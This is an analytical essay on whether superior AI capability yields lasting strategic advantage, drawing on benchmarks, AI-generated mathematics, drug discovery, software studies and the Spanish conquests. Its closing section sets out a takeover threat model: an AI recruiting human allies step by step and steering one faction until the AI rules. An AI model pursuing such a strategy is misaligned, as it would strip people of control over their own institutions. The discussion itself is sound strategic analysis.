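Most of the contests described so far ended within days. A research project can take years, so an AI system that is ahead of people on the first day could still be behind at the end. *RE-Bench* (2024), the best experiment available that year, suggested this. Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

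| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best AI agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | people were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | people scored twice as high as the best agents |

The agents tested ideas more than ten times as fast as people did, which helped most at the start. People made better use of extra hours. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so nobody spent all 32 hours on one attempt. The result therefore partly measures how much experts differ from one another. Copies of one model differ less, so they gain less from extra attempts.

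METR now tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

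Eight-hour tasks, on which people narrowly beat the agents in 2024, are therefore well within the range of newer models. People may still have an advantage over longer periods, because a time horizon measures only whether tasks are completed, while *RE-Bench* scored the quality of the result, which a person with more time could keep improving. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a long project. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and nobody retries the failed ones, it succeeds about 3 percent of the time.

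METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. With only ten long tasks, a model that had a 50 percent chance on each could plausibly solve anywhere from two to eight. Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because people have tried and failed for decades to solve some of its problems.

### Proofs that a computer can check

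A formal proof breaks a mathematical argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use a programming language called Lean. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it.

Automatic checking greatly favours a system that can keep trying. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 1,000-step proof only about once in 23,000 attempts, and without a checker it can't tell which attempt succeeded. If a checker catches each wrong step immediately, the system repeats only that step and finishes the proof after trying about 1,010 steps in total. A person could use the same method but would tire much sooner.

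A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps to prove the result. A system without the right idea could write true but useless statements indefinitely. The checker also accepts correct proofs whether or not the results are new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had found solutions that other people had already published.

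Until recently, writing a formal proof was too laborious for most research. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. AI systems have since taken over much of this labour. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it could now do this in 30 hours. A start-up, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable.

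That is a strong example of the value of patience, since people already had the ideas and the remaining work was enormous. Generous and colleagues suggest more broadly that, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, strategic advantage may come to depend less on highly trained people and more on plentiful computing power and energy. If so, a richer rival could make up for a weaker model by running it more often.

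### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and some of those still open are easy but nobody has worked on them seriously. Solving an "Erdős problem" can therefore sound more impressive than it is. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the problems, selected 68 of the most difficult and interesting for the research organisation Epoch AI. A solution to any of the 68 would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre.

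Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had a mathematics library but no internet access, and only a proof or disproof in Lean counted. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
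|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On the other problems, Astra failed in all 172 attempts. About 7 percent of all its attempts succeeded, and if every attempt had the same chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen about once in 450,000 times. The problems must therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for Astra. It solves a couple of them every time, a few some of the time and most rarely or never. More attempts help only with the problems it solves some of the time.

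Longer attempts may help more than extra ones. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original limit of $300, so Astra might never have solved them in any number of $300 attempts. The price of a successful attempt understates the cost of solving a problem, because the failures cost far more. Epoch spent over $220,000 in all, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000, so about ten times the spending raised the number of solved problems from two to five.

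Some of the failures may have come from the Lean requirement. Epoch gave no credit for an ordinary proof that a model couldn't formalise within the budget, so Astra's mathematical ability may be better than its score indicates.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model. This resembles the Zero Energy security test, where an older model failed on repeated runs and a newer one succeeded every time. The comparison between models is less controlled here, because OpenAI didn't work under Epoch's limits and Epoch also counts solutions by people, but it is still evidence against relying on many runs of a weaker model.

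### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The newer model's solutions were part of a much larger release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. That suggests a success rate of very roughly 9 percent, though the true figure could be higher or lower because a group can cover several problems and some manuscripts report only partial progress. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without that list, outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem the model is unable to solve.

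The release depended surprisingly little on repeated search, since nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid product. That average covers the published results, so it probably leaves out the computing used on the thousands of problems that produced no results.

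OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said that about half the results had come out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't establish a low error rate.

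Only some of the results in the release have formal proofs in Lean. Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third in mid-November, and Infobae put it at 42 percent of the main results at the end of the month. OpenAI may have added proofs in between, or the two outlets may have counted differently. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of those without Lean proofs.

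Checking the rest will be slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". If 58 percent of the manuscripts each need a week of a human expert's time, one person would take about eight years to check them. The AI can produce a new batch long before then, so mathematicians will increasingly have to rely on Lean or leave results unchecked.

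People still have to judge whether the formal statement in Lean matches the original question. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down. A Cambridge team then found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Without the formal version, mathematicians would have had much less reason to trust the result.

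In November, five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted its proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known forces, rests on sound mathematics. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem but did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof covers only the first half of the official problem. The physicist Edward Witten said people could have finished this half by the 1990s if there had been ten researchers like Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the main techniques in the 1980s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the second half and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

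If Witten is right, AI currently has its largest advantage on problems where somebody has found a promising approach but too few people are able or willing to work it through. Technology has many such problems. An engineer may know that a different chip layout could work but not have the years needed to try out the details.

### Ten thousand agents and a rival close behind

The Navier–Stokes work took far more computing power than the average manuscript. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion output tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year, though an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

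Very few competitors could afford an effort on that scale. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were also working on the problem, estimated that the computing cost about $15 million. They also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI says it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that the two had solved a related problem, and it had a checked proof by 6 September. A rumour that a problem is solvable can thus be enough to prompt a well-funded rival to start work on it, and within a week that rival can erase a lead that took years to build.

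OpenAI's lead didn't last long either. Its solution relied on a specially designed outside force on the fluid, and later that autumn Alpöge and Buckmaster announced one that needed no such force. Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* reports that in the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI presented solutions, one day apart, to another old problem about the limits of efficient computation. At least at the top of the field, followers may therefore lag by only days or weeks.

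Alpöge also announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* states that the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, have verified the proof. Globes reports that most of that week's announcements still lacked full verification. If the proof is correct, it is much better evidence of original thinking than Yang–Mills, because it contains ideas that nobody had followed before. Alpöge says he led the joint work to the right setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

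People can still compete with AI in a few areas. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own when rumours spread of an AI proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript on the conjecture that OpenAI released that week. The researchers' hurry suggests they doubted they could stay ahead.

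A mathematical lead is hard to turn into a commercial one, since anyone can use a theorem once it is public. OpenAI's list includes a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which AI training depends on, but Globes points out that this work is theoretical so far and unlikely to reduce computing costs soon. A company could keep such results secret, but rivals with similar models might find the same results within months.

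### AI research without a proof checker

AI research needs little beyond thought and computers, but it has no equivalent of Lean for most of its questions. Some of its tasks do have a clear score. For example, Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model, and the best average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in roughly a year.

A training job that took 100 minutes would take 33 after the earlier speed-up and 2 after the later one, so the earlier one would save most of the time. But a company with the later version could run about 17 experiments while a rival with the earlier version ran one. These figures assume that real training programs contain as much waste as the test program, which is doubtful because experienced engineers have already spent years removing it.

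Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and leading a piece of work doesn't necessarily mean doing it better or faster than a person would. The company has found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. That is unsurprising, because by the bottleneck formula, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast even if the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly.

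An independent test was less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. A rerun of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two studies are too few to estimate a success rate. Agents with a 50 percent chance of producing acceptable work would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors may also have judged an unfamiliar approach to their own question harshly. Even so, the result fits the difference between mathematics and other research. An agent can test whether its code runs, but it has no automatic way to learn that it has chosen an unconvincing experiment. Its ability to keep trying without tiring therefore helps much less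 when an expert must judge each attempt.

### Whether research labour can replace computers

An AI system with excellent research judgement would still need computers to try out its ideas. If clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, a company with better AI can beat one with more chips. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If both inputs start out equally important, a common formula is

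research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is research labour, including work by AI, and C is computing power, both relative to today's level. At σ = 0.5, this formula gives the same results as the bottleneck formula when thinking is half the work. At σ = 1, output is the square root of L × C.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, meaning that labour easily replaces computing power. A second model, which took into account that the most informative experiments have to be about as large as the leading AI systems, which keep growing, gave −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this formula, so the result effectively means that labour can't replace computing power at all.

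Who wins depends on this difference. Suppose a leader's AI gives it 100 times today's research labour, with today's computers. Its rival's weaker AI gives it 10 times today's labour, but the rival has three times as many computers.

| Elasticity σ | Leader's research output | Rival's research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 6.1 |

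The rival wins at low elasticities, even with a tenth of the leader's research labour, but the leader wins easily at high ones, and its advantage can then compound without new chips. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is low and the other is high. Their data also cover only four companies, in years when people did nearly all the research.

The case for easily substituting thought for computing is that researchers can adapt to a shortage of computers. They can test ideas on small models, stop unpromising runs early and write more efficient code, so that the same chips support more experiments. A 52-fold speedup of one training program suggests how large the gains from efficient code might be. More capable AI might also predict the results of many experiments well enough that researchers could skip them.

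The opposing argument is that some methods work on small models but fail on large ones. To learn how a method performs at full size, a researcher has to do at least one full-size run, however good the small-scale evidence is. As the leading models grow, each of these runs uses more of a company's computers, and a richer company can do several when a poorer rival can't do any.

Mathematics avoids most of this problem because a proof that works for every number does not need testing at a larger scale. This favours superior capability, but it also makes mathematics a poor guide to how far an AI company short of chips could get through better thinking alone.

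## Technology that also needs experiments, production and adoption

Unlike a mathematical proof, a new medicine needs experiments, production and adoption. Scientists design a molecule, test it on cells and animals, and then give it to people in a series of trials. If it works, a regulator has to approve it, a factory has to make it, and doctors have to prescribe it. Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, says the whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years.

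The table splits a 12-year project into its steps. The split is only an illustration, because the shares vary a lot between drugs.

| Step | Years | What better thinking can do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 1.5 | do most of the work much faster |
| Tests on cells and animals | 3 | make some tests unnecessary by choosing better candidates |
| Trials in people | 6 | prevent some failures, but not make a disease progress faster |
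| Approval and starting production | 1.5 | speed up the documents, but not the construction of a factory |

By the bottleneck formula, instant design would make this project only 1.14 times as fast. Even if everything except the trials took no time, the project would still take six years, so it could be at most twice as fast as it is today.

Some of the most impressive time savings therefore matter less than they seem to. According to Buntz, Anthropic says the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to document a clinical study from over ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is less than 2 percent of a ten-year project. A drug goes through several studies, so the total saving could be larger, but only if the project is waiting for the documents.

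Better thinking can help more with the trials themselves. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, which shortens recruitment. But if doctors have to follow each patient for two years to see whether the disease returns, the trial still takes at least two years.

The largest saving would come from fewer failures. Suppose each candidate that enters trials has a 10 percent chance of success. A company that tests ten candidates has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one drug approved. If a rival's AI picks candidates with a 20 percent chance of success, the rival needs to test only five to have a 67 percent chance. The more capable AI therefore cuts spending on trials by about half, but the rival doesn't get its drug any sooner than the other company.

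### Fewer tests for each success

There is good evidence that AI can save laboratory work at the start of this process. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins, called binders, to do this. The models worked for a day or two at a time without scientific guidance, using biologists' existing specialist programs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Between 22 and 35 percent bound to their target, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic gives as typical.

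To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder, a laboratory has to test 23 designs at a success rate of 12.5 percent, but only seven at 35 percent. However, it can test all 23 in one batch, and the results take weeks either way, so the better designer mainly saves money. It saves time only if the project would otherwise have needed a second batch.

This calculation also assumes that every design has the same chance of success, but success rates ranged from zero to 90 percent depending on the target. Ninety designs against one bacterial protein produced no confirmed binder, so another ninety of the same kind might have produced none. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a protein that the drug Humira blocks. Mythos Preview is generally the more capable model, but it failed, so a company with only that model would have missed the target.

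Anthropic sells these models, and its figure for typical success comes from other campaigns, some against different targets. A closer comparison is available for RBX1, a target from one of Adaptyv Bio's open competitions, where 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs bound, against 3.7 percent of the competitors' designs. Its top-ranked design also beat the winning entry. The competitors' average includes weak entrants, and the model had internet access and may have learned from earlier entries, but beating the winner is still a strong result. The test measured only binding, not whether any of the designs would be safe or effective in people.

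Anthropic's second test, in chemistry, is easier to misread because most of the laboratory's time was spent waiting. Claude analysed a sample's raw measurements in 23 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report came four days after the first measurement. The laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two kinds of measurement, and the report on the other was ready about two hours after the sample went into the machine. A rival without AI could shorten the wait by hiring another chemist.

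### Who does the laboratory work

A good design is useless until somebody makes the molecule, which takes manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice could replace that skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

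Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed those three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference is far too small to suggest that AI did harm, but the trial doesn't rule out a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

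People with AI did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. Among them, 69 percent grew the cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So AI probably gives beginners a modest benefit but is unlikely to turn them into competent laboratory workers.

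The models also often produced incorrect DNA sequences and lists of materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because hand movements are easier to copy from video than from text.

The trial provides no direct evidence about experts, who could recognise a wrong sequence and use the rest of the answer. It also can't measure the effect of later models, which may make fewer such errors. Most importantly for a contest between firms, the participants decided what to ask and what to do next. An AI system that planned the work, watched through a camera and corrected mistakes might help the same people achieve much more.

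Automating the laboratory is another way to do without skilled laboratory workers. Adaptyv Bio describes a loop in which an AI system designs molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the measurements. In the protein test, Claude finished its designs before the laboratories tested any of them. The test covered only one pass of this loop, so it can't show how much an AI system would gain from repeated feedback.

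Laboratory speed could matter as much as the quality of the AI. Suppose one company's AI needs five rounds of design and testing, while its rival's weaker AI needs ten. If the first company waits three weeks for each round of results, it finishes in 15 weeks. If the rival owns an automated laboratory that returns results in three days, it finishes in just over four weeks.

Standard tests that a laboratory repeats thousands of times, such as checking whether a protein binds, are easier to automate than one-off experiments. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts that robots are close to handling the fiddly tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. If he is right, a company with superior AI will still need skilled people for some time, particularly for experiments nobody has done before.

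### A disputed discovery

Those people were essential to Claude's discovery of a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours on the search. They collected more than 200,000 possible examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, picked out about 3,500 systems and narrowed these to about 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one such enzyme, a layout similar to that of the gene-editing system CRISPR.

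The agents spent about 20,000 hours on this in total, or ten years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis. The agents were therefore much less efficient per hour than a scientist, but the search was quick because so many of them worked at once, and their tirelessness made up for weaker judgement. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas told CNN, in a report that Scripps News carried, that AI excels at searching for a needle in a haystack like this, more than at imaginative breakthroughs.

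After the 21-hour search, progress depended on slower work by people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that human scientists perform all of its laboratory work. The scientists confirmed that the repeated DNA produces small RNA molecules. When Anthropic published the result, they had not shown whether the enzyme is active, what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and no journal had reviewed the work.

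In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre says that he and his colleagues in Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years and had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. They had not published this, but they had used Claude heavily and given it drafts and unpublished findings. Anthropic answered that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

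Mestre doesn't claim to know that Anthropic used his work. He told CNN he thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he also said that experts had computed the data set in advance and that the question was quite narrow. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

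If Claude found the pattern independently, a day of computing matched an observation that specialists made after years in the field. If Mestre's material or expert preparation guided the search, the result is much weaker evidence of superior capability. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the full instructions and a record of what the agents did. An AI company can also lose users to a less capable rival that they trust more. Because of the dispute, Mestre is moving his projects from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before sharing unpublished results with such tools.

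### From written code to used software

Software needs no laboratory and hardly any factory, so one might expect better AI to raise output almost without limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

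| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because AI can write long programs where short ones would do. But even the 180 percent increase in commits led to only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. Unlimited AI work would then raise output by only 26 percent, according to the formula used earlier for research labour and computing power.

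That limit applies only while people do the later steps. The same estimates suggest that agents already do some of the work beyond writing code, and an agent that could also test, review and release a program would move the limit again. The study is observational, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they started a busy project. That would make the estimated increases too large, but it would not easily explain why they shrink so much from one stage to the next.

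User adoption is a further limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need more time to find them. Even if total use is fixed, a company with better AI can still take use away from its rivals, but the marketplace totals don't show whether this happened.

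The number of people who check code can limit what a firm gains from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal after ten months. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, though the paper's more cautious estimate is that AI accounts for only about a 1.5-fold increase.

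The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The company kept up by letting more of them skip human review, and automated review took over much of the rest. Money was not the main obstacle, since spending on one of the AI tools reached $856 per developer a month, which is little compared with a programmer's salary.

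Other research also suggests that AI-written code makes more work for reviewers, but the studies disagree about how. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but the time from first human review to completion was about 20 percent longer.

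The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, so the lighter review caused no obvious collapse in quality. That measure would miss a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or code that no employee understands. A software firm can accept this risk to move faster than a cautious rival, but a drug company can't skip human trials, because the regulator won't approve a drug without them.

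Richer firms may also benefit less from AI because of the old code they already own. AI adoption raised output by about 44 percent in the company's newer code collections, but by only about 12 percent in those created before 2022, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. He and colleagues can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology it uses. Still, if old code also limits AI's benefits at other companies, a new company with little money could gain more from the same model than an established one with millions of lines of code to maintain.

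### How far thinking can get around slow steps

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But it says progress would speed up less in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The 12-year drug project would have to finish in about 14 months to go ten times as fast, which is impossible with six years of trials.

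A superior thinker, however, could change some of these steps by learning more from each experiment, replacing experiments with simulations, or getting other people to do the physical work. The evidence for these possibilities is uneven, and most of it comes from the early steps of research.

In the protein results, better design reduced the number of tests for one binder. This supports the claim that better designers need fewer experiments, but it does not show how many failed drug trials the same capability would prevent. The most useful evidence would come from comparing AI-designed drugs with other drugs for the same diseases that entered trials in the same years. If the AI-designed drugs succeeded twice as often, that would be worth far more to a company than doing the design work in a day.

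Simulation already replaces some laboratory work. In the protein test, each two-day session could use up to 12,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the specialist models, or about 260 processors running continuously. Those models predicted which designs were likely to bind, so the laboratories never had to make the rejected ones. Fukuyama is too pessimistic if he means that simulation can't replace any trial and error. But such models were trained on real measurements. AlphaFold, for example, depended on protein data that scientists had collected over decades, and many fields have no comparable data.

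Simulation becomes less reliable as the object becomes more complicated. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, describes a project in which researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. The researchers had to build nearly 300 of the genomes to find the 16, about 5 percent, that produced working viruses. A mixture of those viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not. Predicting a drug's side effects in thousands of different patients is much harder than predicting whether one small virus can reproduce.

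Paying others is the most practical way for a company with good ideas to get physical work done, and it needs no new technology. Anthropic did this when it sent Claude's designs to outside laboratories. Companies with superior capability benefit when many laboratories compete for customers, because even a small company can rent equipment it could never afford to buy. But if laboratory time is scarce, richer companies have the advantage. For example, if AI lets every drug company produce ten times as many promising designs, the laboratories will have long queues, and the richest customers can pay to go first.

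The protein test doesn't show that an AI system could manage this alone, because Anthropic's staff ordered the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that advice to unskilled workers may achieve little, but an AI with a budget would presumably hire skilled ones. A direct test would give several AI systems and human managers the same research goal and budget, and let them choose, instruct and pay the laboratories themselves.

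Persuasion might also remove delays that money can't. An AI system could write a clearer case for a shorter trial, help to recruit patients or convince doctors to try an unfamiliar drug. None of the laboratory or software studies measured these effects. Persuasion should have a limited effect on the most important step in drug development, because even an exceptionally persuasive application for approval has to contain results from patients.

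## Past technological leads, and rivals with AI of their own

People who expect AI to bring dominance often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Persuasion helped the Spanish a great deal in both conquests.

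### Conquest with other people's armies

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to argue against a simple model of takeover, in which an AI that starts in one laboratory must become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The Spaniards never came close to such strength. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. Kokotajlo would have guessed from a list of their equipment that they could take on a force ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about 10,000 times as large.

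His explanation is that they won allies step by step. An invader persuades some people to obey, defeats one rival at a time and uses each victory to recruit for the next battle. Native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army, or 49 for every Spaniard. If 500 Spaniards fought 100,000 warriors alone, they would be outnumbered 200 to one. They would need 200 times their opponents' quality even in hand-to-hand fighting, where the smaller side is at the least disadvantage in Lanchester's model. With 49 allies each, they would have an army of 25,000, which would need only four times its opponents' quality.

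Cortés's local allies had good reasons to join him. Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought him at first, then supplied thousands of soldiers and received better treatment than its neighbours after the conquest. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk points out that peoples in the region were already looking for allies against the strongest local power. According to the contest formulas, weaker competitors have the most reason to unite when a leader is most dangerous. In this case they united against the Aztecs, who looked like the leader, and so helped the Spanish, who ended up ruling them all.

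Disease makes the Spaniards' own contribution harder to judge. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many of the capital's defenders, including a new emperor, before the final siege. In Peru, the previous emperor's death, probably from an epidemic, set off the civil war that was ending when Pizarro arrived. If disease had reduced 100,000 warriors to 10,000, 500 Spaniards without allies would still have faced 20 opponents each, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the result. But epidemics also kill commanders and disrupt supplies, which may matter more than the number of deaths.

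Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third case, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in about six years. Disease didn't help him, because people there had lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. But he took ports rather than whole empires, so his success doesn't prove that Cortés would have won without smallpox.

In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Kokotajlo replied to those who credit the Spaniards' local allies for the conquest of the Aztecs that an AI system would find allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy, and would end with the AI in charge. This is a good answer to the view that a competitor with few resources must stay weak. But a government considering an alliance with an AI company can learn from the history of Cortés, while the Aztecs' enemies could not have known what the Spaniards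 had done in the Caribbean.

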